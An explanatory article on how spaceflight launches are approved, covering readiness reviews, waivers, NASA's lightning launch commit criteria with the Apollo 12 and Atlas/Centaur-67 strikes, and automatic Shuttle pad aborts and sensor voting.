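# Launch commit criteria, flight readiness reviews and waivers in spaceflight

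## How a launch is approved

Space agencies and launch companies mainly use launch commit criteria, flight readiness reviews and waivers to decide whether a rocket may fly. A launch commit criterion is a written limit that must be met during the countdown for the launch to proceed, such as a maximum wind speed or a minimum tank pressure. A flight readiness review is the formal meeting at which managers and contractors certify that a vehicle is ready to fly, or list what still prevents it from flying. A waiver is documented permission to fly a vehicle that does not meet a requirement.

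NASA developed much of this system and rebuilt parts of it after losing two Space Shuttles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. In both accidents, the fatal fault had appeared on earlier flights, and managers had cleared the Shuttle to keep flying.

A crewed launch passes through roughly six stages. Engineers first set design requirements and analyse hazards, and the agency then certifies the design. A readiness review certifies the particular vehicle, and a management team meets in the last day or two before launch. The launch team checks the commit criteria during the countdown, and the launch director takes a final poll.

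### Requirements, hazards and certification

In a hazard analysis, engineers look for conditions that could cause harm and for what could cause those conditions. The most serious are called catastrophic hazards. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2022) covers Dragon and Starliner, the capsules that SpaceX and Boeing built to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. It defines a catastrophic hazard as a condition that could kill or permanently disable a member of the flight crew or of the ground crew who close the spacecraft, or that could destroy a major part of the system in a way that might kill or permanently disable one of them.

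The usual defence is fault tolerance, the number of failures a system can suffer and still do its job safely. NASA does not let designers count fire extinguishers or crew escape systems toward this number. Some parts, such as a heat shield, cannot have a backup. Engineers list such a part as a critical item, meaning that its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and include a retention rationale, the written justification for keeping it in the design.

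This process produces a baseline of accepted risk, and later reviews mostly look at changes from it. In the Shuttle program, for example, NASA's *Mission Safety Evaluation* for a November 1989 flight listed the factors that had changed, or might change, the risk already accepted in the hazard reports. Reviews for Dragon and Starliner likewise concentrate on what is new since certification and the last flight. This is reasonable because nobody could re-examine an entire spacecraft before every launch, but a risk that engineers misjudged in the baseline may not come up again until something breaks.

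Certification is NASA's documented authorization to use a design, within stated limits, for stated missions. A new capsule goes through a design certification review two to five months before its first test flight. Each operational mission gets a smaller review, no later than four months before launch, that covers anything new or unresolved. If a company changes the design enough to affect the certified baseline, NASA decides whether to certify it again. NASA can also cancel a certification over an unacceptable risk.

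### The readiness review and its certificate

Certification applies to a design, while readiness applies to one vehicle on one flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* how Shuttle contractors certified their own hardware in writing. The result then went up through successive reviews, from project and program managers to NASA's Associate Administrator for Space Flight, who chaired the final review about two weeks before launch. For Dragon and Starliner, the manager of the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office that buys the flights, chairs one review, and the Associate Administrator for Space Operations then chairs an agency-wide review. The agency board includes the managers of the crew and space station programs, a manager from the company, the agency's chief engineer, its chief medical and safety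 officers, and the directors of three NASA centers.

At the end of the review, the chair polls the members, and each gives a recommendation. A "no" does not by itself stop the launch, because the chair only has to consider the poll when deciding. A member who disagrees can support the decision anyway or raise a formal dissent. The chair must pass a dissent up to senior management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator, but if the managers above accept the risk, the dissent is recorded and the flight goes ahead. Declining to sign the certificate of flight readiness has more effect than voting no. The certificate counts as endorsed only when all the signatures are on it, so on paper an official can hold up the launch by not signing.

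The technical authorities also sit on these boards. They are engineering, safety and medical officials outside the program's chain of command, and they must agree before the program waives a requirement. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace the arrangement to a recommendation by the board that investigated the loss of Columbia.

In the certificate, the Associate Administrator concludes that the system is ready "pending satisfactory completion of standard open work" and, based on that conclusion and the remaining risk, authorizes astronauts to fly. Standard open work is work known in advance that cannot finish until a planned later event. Any other unfinished work is non-standard, and if it will remain open at the agency review, the responsible office must file an exception naming the statement it cannot endorse. An office does not need to file an exception if an approved waiver already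 covers the shortfall, so a certificate can have no exceptions and still depend on many waivers. The center directors attest that the program has dealt with these departures satisfactorily, but their statements do not list the departures.

No one at the review certifies that a flight is safe. In *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* (Stahl, 2026), Paul Hill, a former NASA director of mission operations, said the agency thinks in terms of how much risk it has accepted and does not sort missions into "safe" and "unsafe".

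### The last two days

A mission management team then takes over. For the Shuttle, its responsibility began 48 hours before launch and lasted until the crew had left the vehicle after landing. The team held a formal meeting one day before launch to close out remaining work and action items, review new or continuing anomalies, and hear the weather forecast for the launch site and for emergency landing sites around the world.

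The team can scrub a launch, or call off the attempt for the day. It scrubbed Challenger's launch at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January 1986 because of crosswinds, then asked everyone concerned to name any constraint on launching within 24 hours. A launch constraint is an open problem that formally blocks a launch until someone resolves or waives it. Such a poll reveals only problems that the people asked know about and think worth raising. Nobody named a constraint affecting the booster rockets, and Challenger launched the next morning. One existed, and a project manager had been waiving it flight by flight, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials above him had not known of it.

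For Dragon and Starliner, the company holds a launch readiness review after NASA's, and the company and NASA's program managers jointly decide whether to proceed.

Before the countdown, engineers write troubleshooting steps for each launch commit criterion, and managers approve what to do about each expected result. Flight rules do the same for the period after liftoff. Deciding in advance means nobody has to argue the merits of a limit under time pressure. NASA defines both launch commit criteria and flight rules as redline limits. In its narrower use, a redline is a limit on a measured value, and crossing it stops the countdown or shuts down an engine, usually automatically.

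Near the end of the countdown, the launch director asks each position in the control room for a "go" or "no go". The launch director makes the decision within the agreed limits, but cannot waive a broken criterion. If a criterion is broken, the attempt ends unless approved troubleshooting clears the fault or the management team agrees to a change or a waiver. On the Shuttle, according to NASA's review of its pre-launch work after Challenger, the management team helped the program manager settle issues that fell outside the launch director's rules, and recommended changes to launch rules and redlines. On Dragon and Starliner, the team approves such changes and waivers itself.

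### Who owns the vehicle

The sequence is similar whoever builds the rocket. What shifts is who makes the claim of readiness and who accepts the risk.

| | Vehicle NASA owns (Shuttle, SLS and Orion) | Ride NASA buys (Dragon, Starliner) | Purely commercial launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who claims readiness | Contractors and NASA projects, element by element | The company, for the whole system | The company |
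| Who accepts the risk | NASA | NASA for its crew, with the company | The company; the regulator rules on danger to the public |
| Who runs the countdown and chairs the management team | NASA | The company, with NASA on the team | The company |
| Where a dissenter's appeal ends | NASA Administrator | NASA Administrator, for the NASA side | The company's own management |

The approval process for the Space Launch System (SLS) and Orion, the rocket and capsule that sent four astronauts toward the Moon in April 2026, follows the Shuttle's pattern. Hill attended one of the readiness reviews for that flight, Artemis II, and told Stahl that it sounded like NASA "when we were at our best". He is well informed but not a neutral observer, since he had chaired the independent review that backed NASA's plan for the capsule's heat shield.

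When NASA buys a flight from a company, the company asserts that its system is ready and NASA checks the assertion. How closely it checks depends on the risk. NASA's offices consider how experienced the company's staff are, whether the design has flown before and how large the margins are. They then decide whether to follow the company's work, analyse it jointly or repeat parts of it independently. The company chairs the management team, but NASA keeps the right to approve any risk to crew or mission beyond what the readiness review accepted. The capsule also needs a separate approval to return, so the Associate Administrator chairs a return readiness review before it undocks.

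NASA's boards have no role in a launch that does not involve the agency. The company decides whether to launch, under a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is responsible for public safety, not mission success. The FAA's main power over a company comes after a mishap, an accident or failure that meets a written definition and triggers an investigation. The vehicle can then launch again only after the FAA makes a return-to-flight determination, which it can do before the investigation closes.

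### Waivers and deviations

Under NASA policy, projects must comply with every requirement unless someone formally grants relief from it. *NPR 8715.3E*, a NASA safety directive, describes requesting relief as "an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements".

A project can be released from a requirement through a deviation or a waiver, depending on when the release is granted. NASA's software handbook, which explains the agency's procedural requirements, defines a deviation as a documented authorization that releases a project from a requirement before that requirement is put under configuration control at the level that will implement it. A waiver is the same authorization granted after that point. Under configuration control, changing an approved document requires a formal decision.

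Suppose a requirement states that a fuel valve must close within 2 seconds. If the engine contractor reports that its valve takes 2.3 seconds while the requirement is still in draft, NASA can release it from the 2-second limit by granting a deviation. If the requirement is already under configuration control when a test shows that the finished valve takes 2.3 seconds, flying it requires a waiver. The shortfall is the same, but at the deviation stage the engineers could still have easily chosen another valve. By the time someone requests a waiver, the hardware exists and may be on the launch pad, and every alternative would take time.

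The terms vary. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a US military handbook, uses "deviation" for permission that a contractor seeks before, during or after manufacture, so the word covers both parts of the valve example.

Who can approve a waiver depends on who set the requirement. For agency-wide rules, such as the software requirements, the request goes to the technical authority. NASA's Ames Research Center tells staff that relief from a program's own requirements comes from within the program or from the official with decision authority over it. Launch commit criteria are normally a program's own limits, so a management team can waive one on launch day. NASA's software handbook notes that relief from the agency's procedural requirements can run only for a specific period. NASA's *Waiver Process*, a set of training slides from the 2000s, reserves permanent relief for requirements that are irrelevant or impossible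 to apply, and expressly excludes those that are too hard, too expensive or too slow to meet.

### Four ways to fly outside a limit

The ordinary response to a missed limit is to fix the hardware. While preparing Challenger's last flight, technicians tightened the studs that hold the boosters to the launch platform, and one stretched by 0.0570 inch against a required minimum of 0.0599. Later attempts reached only 0.0559. They replaced the stud, got 0.0604, and closed the problem report. (The stud had nothing to do with the accident.)

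When nobody fixes the hardware, a program has four ways to fly anyway, and the slow valve serves for all of them.

The approving authority can waive the limit. The requirement stays at 2 seconds, and the record shows that this valve misses it and who agreed to the waiver. The request should rest on a flight rationale, the written argument that flying with a known problem is acceptably safe. Waiving leaves the clearest record, but repeated waivers are harder to judge. By the fifth request, the applicant can point to four successful flights, which may be evidence about the valve or may be luck.

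It can rewrite the limit to 2.5 seconds for every valve. Under the military handbook, this is an engineering change because it alters the governing document, which a deviation does not. Rewriting the limit is right when the old number was arbitrary or tests have since shown that slower closing does no harm. But from then on, a valve that closes in 2.3 seconds needs no paperwork, and any further drift starts from 2.5. An agenda for a Shuttle readiness review, in a NASA (2008) package, lists "Changes/Waivers" to program requirements on a single line, though changes and waivers have quite different effects on the next flight.

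It can reclassify the problem so that the limit no longer applies. Engineers might decide that slow closing is a maintenance matter and not a question of flight safety. The 2-second rule stays in place, but the valve no longer violates it. Sometimes this is correct because the first classification was wrong. But the new label assumes that slow closing doesn't affect flight safety, and a review board is less likely to test that claim when it is made through a label. The rule in the training slides that "too hard" does not count as "not applicable" is aimed at the crudest form of reclassification.

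The team can also judge that the limit was met. For example, the sensor may lag by 0.4 seconds, so that the valve really closes in 1.9 seconds. This judgement needs no waiver, so no one outside the team has to hear of it. An inspection on the morning of the Challenger launch shows how ordinary such judgements are. The NASA review recorded that frost and ice on the external fuel tank, including some areas already under waiver, were typical of earlier missions and violated no launch commit criterion. Only the second finding is a judgement about the limit, since the first compares the frost and ice with precedent.

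The same managers can often choose among these routes, so the number of waivers is a poor measure of how strictly a program keeps its rules. A program with hardly any may be meeting its requirements or may have loosened them. The route also doesn't show whether the decision was a good one, since a waiver can rest on months of testing and a limit can be rewritten only because managers want to stop writing waivers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the bad outcome "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of a departure from expected performance as normal. To the people involved, each step toward it can look like the engineering judgement that NASA's own directives encourage. Reviewers therefore need to ask whether each exception, from the Shuttle's seals to Orion's heat shield, is sound engineering or a step toward normalizing deviance.

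## Lightning rules: how a launch limit is written and revised

The lightning rules show how a program can loosen a safety limit without normalizing deviance. They grew mainly out of two launches, Apollo 12 in 1969 and Atlas/Centaur-67 in 1987, in which the rocket triggered the lightning that struck it. NASA and the US Air Force have since revised the rules repeatedly, often to reduce needless delays.

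### Apollo 12

On the morning of 14 November 1969, a cold front was crossing Kennedy Space Center in Florida as the Apollo 12 crew waited to launch to the Moon. Light rain was falling from clouds that extended from about 1,000 feet to above 20,000 feet. Thunderstorms near the pad had ended the evening before, and observers saw no lightning before liftoff.

Before Apollo 12 launched, launch teams worried about lightning during ascent only if there was natural lightning around the launch complex, according to the official investigation, *Analysis of Apollo 12 Lightning Incident* (Godfrey, Mathews and McDivitt, 1970). Nobody had considered that the rocket might trigger a strike. Roeder and McNamara, of the Air Force weather squadron at Cape Canaveral, write in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that the only launch rule on lightning was to avoid flying through thunderstorm clouds.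 Instruments near the pad were recording rapidly changing electric fields on the morning of the Apollo 12 launch, but no launch rule used their readings.

Apollo 12 lifted off at 11:22 a.m. At 36.5 seconds, with the rocket at 6,400 feet, lightning passed through it between the cloud and the ground. At 52 seconds and 14,400 feet, a second discharge occurred inside the cloud.

The first strike took all three fuel cells, the spacecraft's main source of electricity, off line but did not damage them. The investigators concluded that the sudden jump in voltage had probably tripped the circuits that disconnected each cell during an overload. Two batteries meant for reentry took over the load. The voltage then fell so low that the equipment feeding most electrical measurements to the ground stopped working. The second strike made the spacecraft's guidance platform, its reference for which way it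 was pointing, tumble.

*Flight Control in the Apollo Program*, by Kranz and Covington, describes the recovery. Controllers at first thought the rocket's exhaust was blocking the radio signal. They regained the signal at 60 seconds but had little information about the electrical system. John Aaron, the engineer who monitored it, asked the crew to switch to backup signal equipment, which they did at 98 seconds. Aaron then saw that the fuel cells were disconnected and asked the crew to reset them. Two came back at 144 seconds and the third at 171.

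The Saturn V rocket had its own guidance computer and stayed on course throughout. Just after the first strike, the computer received a pitch reading that had changed by 2.8 degrees in 40 milliseconds. Its program rejected any change above 0.4 degrees as implausible, so the computer used the previous reading. Apollo 12 permanently lost nine nonessential sensors but continued to the Moon.

### How a rocket triggers lightning

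The investigators concluded that the energy in the discharge came from the cloud, not from static electricity built up on the rocket. Photographs and instruments showed a discharge much like natural lightning, which implied an energy of at least 100 million joules. They estimated that the rocket and its exhaust could have stored no more than 10,000 joules.

Separated electric charges in a cloud create an electric field, measured in volts per meter. Air at sea level breaks down and conducts at about 3 million volts per meter, and weaker fields are enough at higher altitudes. A rocket and its hot exhaust plume form a long conductor. The Saturn V was 364 feet long, and the investigators assumed the conducting part of its plume could be up to five times as long. Voltage evens out along a conductor, so the voltage difference that was spread over that length becomes concentrated in the air at the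 two ends. Godfrey and colleagues estimated this could strengthen the field at the rocket's nose several hundredfold.

If the factor is 300, a field of 10,000 volts per meter is enough to cause breakdown. The fair-weather field under a clear sky is only a few hundred volts per meter, and multiplying it by 300 gives roughly 100,000, which is far too weak to cause breakdown. A rocket can therefore launch safely on a clear day but can trigger lightning in a cloud that would not have produced any by itself.

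A site with few thunderstorms still needs lightning rules. Before 1998, these rules scrubbed 5.4 percent of launches at Vandenberg in California, where thunderstorms are rare, and 4.7 percent at Cape Canaveral, near the area with the most thunderstorms in the United States.

The lightning rules rely on things that forecasters can observe, such as the type of cloud, its distance and the time since it last produced lightning, instead of a limit on the electric field along the flight path. Instruments on the ground could not measure the field aloft, according to Weather Modification History's *triggered lightning avoidance for space launches*. An aircraft can measure it, but Roeder and McNamara explained that the field can change within minutes and that the aircraft must leave the area before launch. Clouds build up charge mostly where ice and liquid water mix, so many limits depend on the temperature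 at the cloud's top.

Godfrey and colleagues proposed four launch rules of this kind:

- Do not fly through a thunderstorm cloud, within 5 miles of one, or within 3 miles of its anvil, the flat sheet of cloud that spreads from its top.
- Do not fly through cold-front or squall-line clouds that extend above 10,000 feet.
- Do not fly through middle cloud layers at least 6,000 feet deep that contain the freezing level.
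- Do not fly through cumulus clouds with tops at 10,000 feet or higher.

The second rule would have kept Apollo 12 from launching. The investigators estimated that the new limits would lower the chance of meeting a launch window by a few percent. They recommended no changes to the spacecraft's hardware because they judged its existing protection to be enough if launches avoided the worst clouds. NASA did plan a software change to keep the guidance platform from tumbling on Apollo 13 as it had on Apollo 12.

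### Atlas/Centaur-67

On 26 March 1987, an uncrewed Atlas/Centaur rocket carrying a Navy communications satellite left Cape Canaveral through heavy cloud. An expert panel judged the weather similar to that at Apollo 12's launch in *Sensitivity of the Space Program to Weather Elements*, published by National Academies Press. About 48 seconds after liftoff, the rocket triggered a four-stroke lightning flash to the ground. According to *The Atlas/Centaur lightning strike incident*, a paper that drew on NASA's investigation, the current induced a stray signal in the wiring of the upper stage's digital computer. The panel wrote that this disrupted the computer's memory and caused an unplanned turn. The rocket swung partly sideways to the airflow and began to break up. At about 70 seconds, the range safety officer ordered it destroyed to protect people below from large debris.

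Launch rules based on the clear warning from Apollo 12 had existed for 17 years, but the early defense of the launch decision rested on a different rule, which banned liftoff if there was lightning within five miles of the pad. In the Los Angeles Times article *Four Lightning Bolts Linked to Electrical Failure on Rocket*, Busse, the head of NASA's review board, said that as far as he knew the team had not violated any launch restriction. He cited a recorded strike 17.8 miles away, 16 minutes before launch. That distance showed that natural lightning was not close, but not whether the cloud over the pad held enough charge for a rocket to trigger a strike.

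The Cape also had a network of field mills, sensors that measure the electric field at the ground, which had been recording since at least 1976.

The finished investigation was less favorable to the launch team than Busse's first account. *The Cape, Chapter 3, Section 6*, a history of launches from Cape Canaveral, reports that investigators found "no convincing evidence" that the crew had met the criterion of avoiding potential electrical hazards. They also recommended clearer directives on the duties of launch team members. The two accounts differ partly because Busse asked whether anyone had broken a limit, while the investigators asked whether the team had shown that it met one.

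The current standard (NASA, 2023) requires the launch operator to have "clear and convincing evidence" that no lightning criterion is violated. If it is unclear which rule covers a cloud, the operator must apply every rule that might. According to Roeder and McNamara, a weather team of up to eight people at the Cape in the mid-2000s had to agree unanimously, and treated a rule as violated if any member had a doubt.

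### The current rules

NASA's standard contains 35 requirements covering ten kinds of hazard. NASA endorses the standard but does not mandate it, so it binds a program only if the program's own requirements or contracts adopt it. US Space Force and FAA rules also refer to it. The table gives the main limits, with distances measured from the flight path in nautical miles (1 nmi is about 1.15 miles). Except for the friction-charging limit, the cloud limits mainly concern clouds that are too thick to see through clearly or that return a radar echo of at least 0 dBZ (dBZ is the unit of echo strength).

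| Hazard | No launch | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning | For 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nmi, or after lightning in a thunderstorm that lies within 10 nmi | The cloud that produced a nearby strike is itself beyond 10 nmi, and field mills near the strike and the path have read below 1,000 volts per meter for 15 minutes |
| Electric field at the ground | For 15 minutes after a reading of 1,000 volts per meter or more within 5 nmi | The reading was below 1,500, and any thick clouds within 10 nmi are warm and have not recently been part of a tall, cold one |
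| Cumulus cloud | Through it if its top is at −5 °C or colder; within 5 nmi if −10 °C or colder; within 10 nmi if −20 °C or colder | None at these temperatures; flight through tops between +5 and −5 °C requires a rainless cloud and a weak field at the ground |
| Anvil attached to its parent cloud | Through it or within 3 nmi; for 3 hours after lightning if it is 3 to 5 nmi away; for 30 minutes if 5 to 10 nmi | The nearby part is entirely colder than 0 °C; within 3 nmi, the radar echo near the path must also be below 7.5 dBZ |
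| Detached anvil | Through it until 4 hours after its last lightning and 3 hours after it detached; shorter waits farther away | Much the same as for an attached anvil |
| Debris cloud left by a storm | Through it or within 3 nmi, for 3 hours after it forms or last produces lightning | The nearby part is entirely colder than 0 °C and has a weak radar echo |
| Fronts and other disturbed weather | Through cloud with tops colder than 0 °C and moderate rain or melting ice within 5 nmi | None |
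| Thick cloud layer | Through a layer at least 4,500 feet thick with any part between 0 and −20 °C | A weak radar echo, or a high ice cloud never connected to storm clouds |
| Cloud formed from smoke | Through it until 60 minutes after it separates from the smoke plume | None |
| Friction with ice particles | Through cloud at −10 °C or colder while flying slower than 3,000 feet per second | The rocket's surfaces conduct the charge away, or tests show that it is harmless |

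The standard also limits how an operator can use these exceptions. An operator who relies on a field mill or a radar calculation to gain a launch opportunity must use all the applicable readings, and no one may switch off an instrument to appear to meet a requirement. The weather team must also report any lightning hazard that the written rules miss, and the launch authority must not launch if it finds the hazard is real.

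### A countdown under the rules

Suppose a launch window runs from 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. and a thunderstorm lies 8 nmi from the flight path. A lightning flash in the storm at 5:40 starts a 30-minute wait, so the earliest launch time is 6:10. A second flash at 5:55 restarts the wait and moves the earliest time to 6:25. At 6:12 a field mill 3 nmi from the path reads 1,200 volts per meter, which starts a 15-minute wait that ends at 6:27. The exception for readings below 1,500 does not apply because the storm has a cold top and is within 10 nmi.

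At 6:27 both waits are over, but the team still can't launch. The top of the storm cloud is at −25 °C, and the rules prohibit launching when a cumulus cloud between 5 and 10 nmi from the flight path has a top at −20 °C or colder. No fixed wait clears this limit, so the storm has to weaken or move. By 6:40 it has drifted to 11 nmi from the path.

Its anvil now trails back to 4 nmi from the path. At that distance, the rocket must wait three hours after the last lightning, until 8:55, nearly an hour after the window closes. However, the forecasters find that all of the anvil within 5 nmi is at −15 °C or colder, so the exception applies. If the other criteria are satisfied, the rocket can launch at 6:40. Before 2005, the anvil rule required a three-hour wait within 5 nmi regardless of the cloud's temperature, so the same anvil would have forced a scrub.

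Storms forced the team to scrub an Atlas 5 launch on 30 June 2022. The two-hour window opened at 6 p.m., and the team paused the countdown in the hope that the storms would clear, but gave up at about 7:30, according to Spaceflight Now's *Atlas 5 launch scrubbed due to stormy weather* (2022). Shortly before the window opened, two limits were blocking the launch, one on lightning within 10 miles and one on cumulus clouds, according to Fox Weather's *ULA rocket finds enough clearing to launch in Florida's stormy weather pattern*. Technicians drained the cryogenic propellants and prepared for another countdown the next day.

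### Who revises the rules

After Atlas/Centaur-67, several working groups made recommendations, some of which conflicted. NASA and the Air Force set up an advisory committee of scientists, which became the Lightning Advisory Panel. Its members in the mid-2000s came from universities, government laboratories and industry, and the panel was deliberately independent of launch operations. Proposed changes went to the panel. If the panel recommended a change, the weather offices that applied the rules decided whether to accept it, and then launch companies, safety officials and several military and NASA organizations reviewed it. Roeder and McNamara wrote that even a one-word change went back to the panel. Forecasters trained on a new rule and passed tests before using it.

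Vehicle operators and range safety staff asked the panel to explain the scientific case for each rule. *Rationales for the Lightning Flight-Commit Criteria* (Willett, Merceret and colleagues, 2010) did so forty years after the rules that followed Apollo 12. Roeder and McNamara noted that people had long wanted such a document but that other work and a lack of money had delayed it. Willett, Merceret and colleagues published a newer version, *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, in 2016. NASA warns in its standard that the rationale document can lag behind the latest rules because editing it takes a long time. A forecaster who wants to know why a limit has its present value may therefore find the reasons for an older one.

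The evidence for loosening the rules has come largely from aircraft carrying field mills through and around clouds. After flights between 1990 and 1992, the 1993–94 revision allowed rockets, under certain conditions, to fly through cumulus clouds with tops as cold as −5 °C, compared with the previous limit of +5 °C.

A second campaign in 2000 and 2001 had a similar purpose. Kennedy Space Center quoted the campaign's lead scientist, Hugh Christian, who hoped to show that the criteria could be more flexible and still be at least as safe. The first result instead led to a stricter rule. Forecasters measured their distances from the edge of a cloud, which they defined on radar as the place where the echo fell to 10 dBZ. The aircraft found fields strong enough for triggered lightning outside that edge, where the echo was close to 5 dBZ. In 2003 the rule makers moved the edge to 0 dBZ, which enlarged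 the area that rockets had to avoid.

The campaign led to looser anvil rules in 2005. Roeder and McNamara estimated that these would increase launch opportunities by an average of 30 percent when anvils were present, but save only about $75,000 a year. The scientists had also hoped to improve the rule on thick cloud layers, but they collected no data on such clouds because of a minor drought during the campaign. The authorities left that rule unchanged, even though Roeder and McNamara considered it the most conservative, with a false-alarm rate of up to 90 percent.

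### Lost launches and the strike-free record

Roeder and McNamara reported, from a 1995 study, that the lightning rules had scrubbed nearly 5 percent of launches at the Cape and delayed 35 percent. A scrub cost between $150,000 and more than $1 million, depending on the rocket. The rules have been revised several times since, so these figures are a poor guide to current losses. False-alarm rates can only be estimated, because no one can observe what would have happened if a rocket kept on the pad had launched.

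The benefit is harder to measure. NASA's standard states that no launch vehicle has intercepted or triggered lightning in the United States since Atlas/Centaur-67 flew and the rules began to be applied rigorously. NASA approved that statement in September 2023, so it does not cover later launches.

The clean record since 1987 is, by itself, weaker evidence than it sounds, because strikes were rare even under the older rules. Between the 1970 rules and September 2023, there was one confirmed triggered strike on a US launch, in 1987. If that strike was equally likely to happen at any time in those 54 years, the chance of its falling in the first 17 was about one in three. If a possible strike on an Atlas in 1976 also counts, the chance of both falling in the first 17 years is about one in ten. The clean record would be stronger evidence if there were more launches in later years. Even so, better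 forecasting and tougher electronics could account for some of it, and rules much stricter than necessary would produce the same record.

Aircraft measurements are better evidence that the rules address a real danger, because they show directly which clouds hold strong electric fields. They also show where a limit is too strict, which a record of successful launches cannot do.

### Loosening a limit during a countdown

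Strict limits create pressure for waivers. The National Academies panel found that launch officials had issued an average of two waivers of launch criteria per Shuttle launch up to the late 1980s. It linked this to poor information about how much risk each kind of weather posed. It also feared that overcautious new rules would leave so few chances to launch that the launch director would have to waive them. The panel recommended measuring the hazards and setting the limits accordingly.

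Successful waivers are poor evidence for loosening a launch limit, as the thick-cloud rule illustrates. Suppose that nine out of ten launches blocked by the rule would have been safe. If managers waived it four times, the chance that all four rockets would avoid a dangerous electric field would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Managers considering a fifth waiver would probably have a perfect record to point to, though each launch had carried a one-in-ten chance of meeting a dangerous field. Even a lightning strike might not have changed their minds, because rockets can survive strikes, as Apollo 12 did twice.

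Forecasters at the Cape had a good argument for relaxing a different limit. On some summer mornings, the electric field at the ground rose above the launch threshold just after sunrise, with no significant clouds nearby. Usually only one field mill was affected, which suggested that the charge lay in a layer of air too shallow to endanger a rocket. In early summer 1996, this "sunrise effect" threatened to scrub a Shuttle launch. It faded in time for the Shuttle to launch on schedule, but the incident led NASA to fund a study later that summer in which researchers sent field mills up on balloons.

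The balloons confirmed that the layer was shallow, and the rule makers then allowed launches with readings of up to 1,500 volts per meter during the sunrise effect. They later replaced that allowance with the general exception in the current rules, which depends on the clouds within 10 nmi. A waiver on the morning of the launch would have relied on the same argument before anyone had tested it. The revised rule also gave the next launch team conditions to check instead of the precedent a waiver would have set.

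## Automatic stops in the last minutes of a countdown

In the last minutes of a countdown, tanks reach flight pressure and engines ignite, and a fault can wreck the rocket before anyone can react. Launch teams therefore have computers enforce many of the final limits by comparing measurements with redlines and stopping the count when a reading crosses one. Some stops result from a real fault and others from a broken sensor. Engineers may need weeks to find out which, and managers then have to decide whether to change the limit.

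### The Shuttle's last nine minutes

The Shuttle's countdown had several planned pauses, the last nine minutes before liftoff. After the launch director polled the team and gave permission to continue, the ground launch sequencer, a program running on computers at Kennedy Space Center, took over. It issued commands in a fixed order, checked the vehicle's readings, and could hold the clock at set milestones if something was wrong.

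With 7 minutes 30 seconds left in the countdown, the walkway to the Shuttle's crew cabin swung back. At 5 minutes the crew started the power units that drove the hydraulics. The wing flaps and engine nozzles then moved through a test pattern, and at 1 minute 57 seconds the ground system closed the hydrogen tank's vent so that helium could pressurize the tank.

Thirty-one seconds before liftoff, the ground computers handed control to the redundant set launch sequencer, a program that ran on several of the Shuttle's own computers at once. These computers started the three main engines a fraction of a second apart, beginning 6.6 seconds before liftoff, according to *SRB Ignition*, a NASA description of the launch sequence. If any engine failed to reach 90 percent thrust within three seconds, the computers shut down all three. Meanwhile, an arming signal charged capacitors to about 40 volts,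 with a minimum of 20, so that they could fire the boosters' igniters.

The boosters lit last because they burned solid propellant and nobody could turn them off. After they ignited, the crew could not begin any abort until the boosters burned out, about two minutes into the flight. Starting the main engines first gave the computers a few seconds to test them while bolts still held the Shuttle to the pad.

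According to Air & Space Magazine, launch teams ran several simulations before every launch, and the last one, with the astronauts aboard, always ended with an abort after engine start.

### Five aborts after engine start

The onboard computers stopped five Shuttle launches after the engines had begun to start.

| Flight | Stopped | Time before liftoff | Cause | Launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-41-D | 26 June 1984 | 4 seconds | Sluggish fuel valve on engine 3 | 65 days later |
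| STS-51-F | 12 July 1985 | 3 seconds | Slow coolant valve on engine 2 | 17 days later |
| STS-55 | 22 March 1993 | 3 seconds | Leaking valve kept engine 3 from igniting fully | 35 days later |
| STS-51 | 12 August 1993 | 3 seconds | Faulty fuel-flow sensor on engine 2 | 31 days later |
| STS-68 | 18 August 1994 | 1.9 seconds | High turbopump temperature on engine 3, traced to a drifting fuel-flow meter | 43 days later |

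Three of the five stops caught faulty valves. On STS-51-F, for example, the coolant valve had to close from fully open to 70 percent before the engine could ignite and build up thrust, and it moved too slowly, according to AmericaSpace's *I Didn't Touch a Thing* (2020). The stop on STS-51 was a false alarm. On STS-68, the engine really was running hot, but the cause was a bad measurement. The engine's computer was using a drifting flow meter to set the fuel mixture.

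A stop on the pad has its own hazards. On STS-41-D, engine 1 never lit, but the displays did not show that the computers had shut it down, and for a moment it seemed that it might still be burning. NASA later wrote that a single engine burning on the pad would have led to disaster. A hydrogen fire had also broken out at the Shuttle's tail, and the crew would have run through its invisible flames if they had left the cabin at once.

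The false alarm on STS-51 delayed the launch about as long as the real fault on STS-55 did. A month's delay is still far less serious than an engine failure just after liftoff, so engineers could reasonably set the pad limits strict enough to cause some unnecessary stops. The five aborts can't be used to work out how often the limits failed to stop a launch when they should have, but this happened at least once, on STS-93 in 1999. A pin came loose inside engine 3 as it started and broke several of the tubes that cool the nozzle. Hydrogen leaked out, but no reading crossed a redline, and the Shuttle lifted off. The leak made the engines use more oxygen than planned, so they shut down slightly early when the oxygen ran low, but the crew still reached orbit.

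### How sensors vote

A redline that depends on one sensor stops the launch whenever that sensor fails and reads past the limit. Engineers therefore often install several sensors and require some number of them to agree before the launch is stopped. Suppose there are three, each of which independently gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, and the computer stops the launch only if at least two read past the limit. The chance that exactly two give false alarms is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, or 0.000297. The chance that all three do is 0.01³, or 0.000001. The total is about 0.03 percent, roughly a thirtieth of the rate for one sensor.

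The same calculation applies to missed faults. If each sensor misses a real fault 1 percent of the time, the vote misses it when at least two of the three sensors do, which again happens about 0.03 percent of the time. Other voting rules make one kind of error rarer and the other more common.

| Rule | False stops | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
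| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

These figures assume that the sensors fail independently, so one failure doesn't make another more likely. But sensors on the same engine often share a design, power supply or connector, or are exposed to the same vibration. Suppose there is also a 0.1 percent chance that a shared cause makes all three read high together. The two-of-three vote then gives a false alarm about 0.13 percent of the time, more than four times the earlier figure, and adding more sensors of the same kind barely helps.

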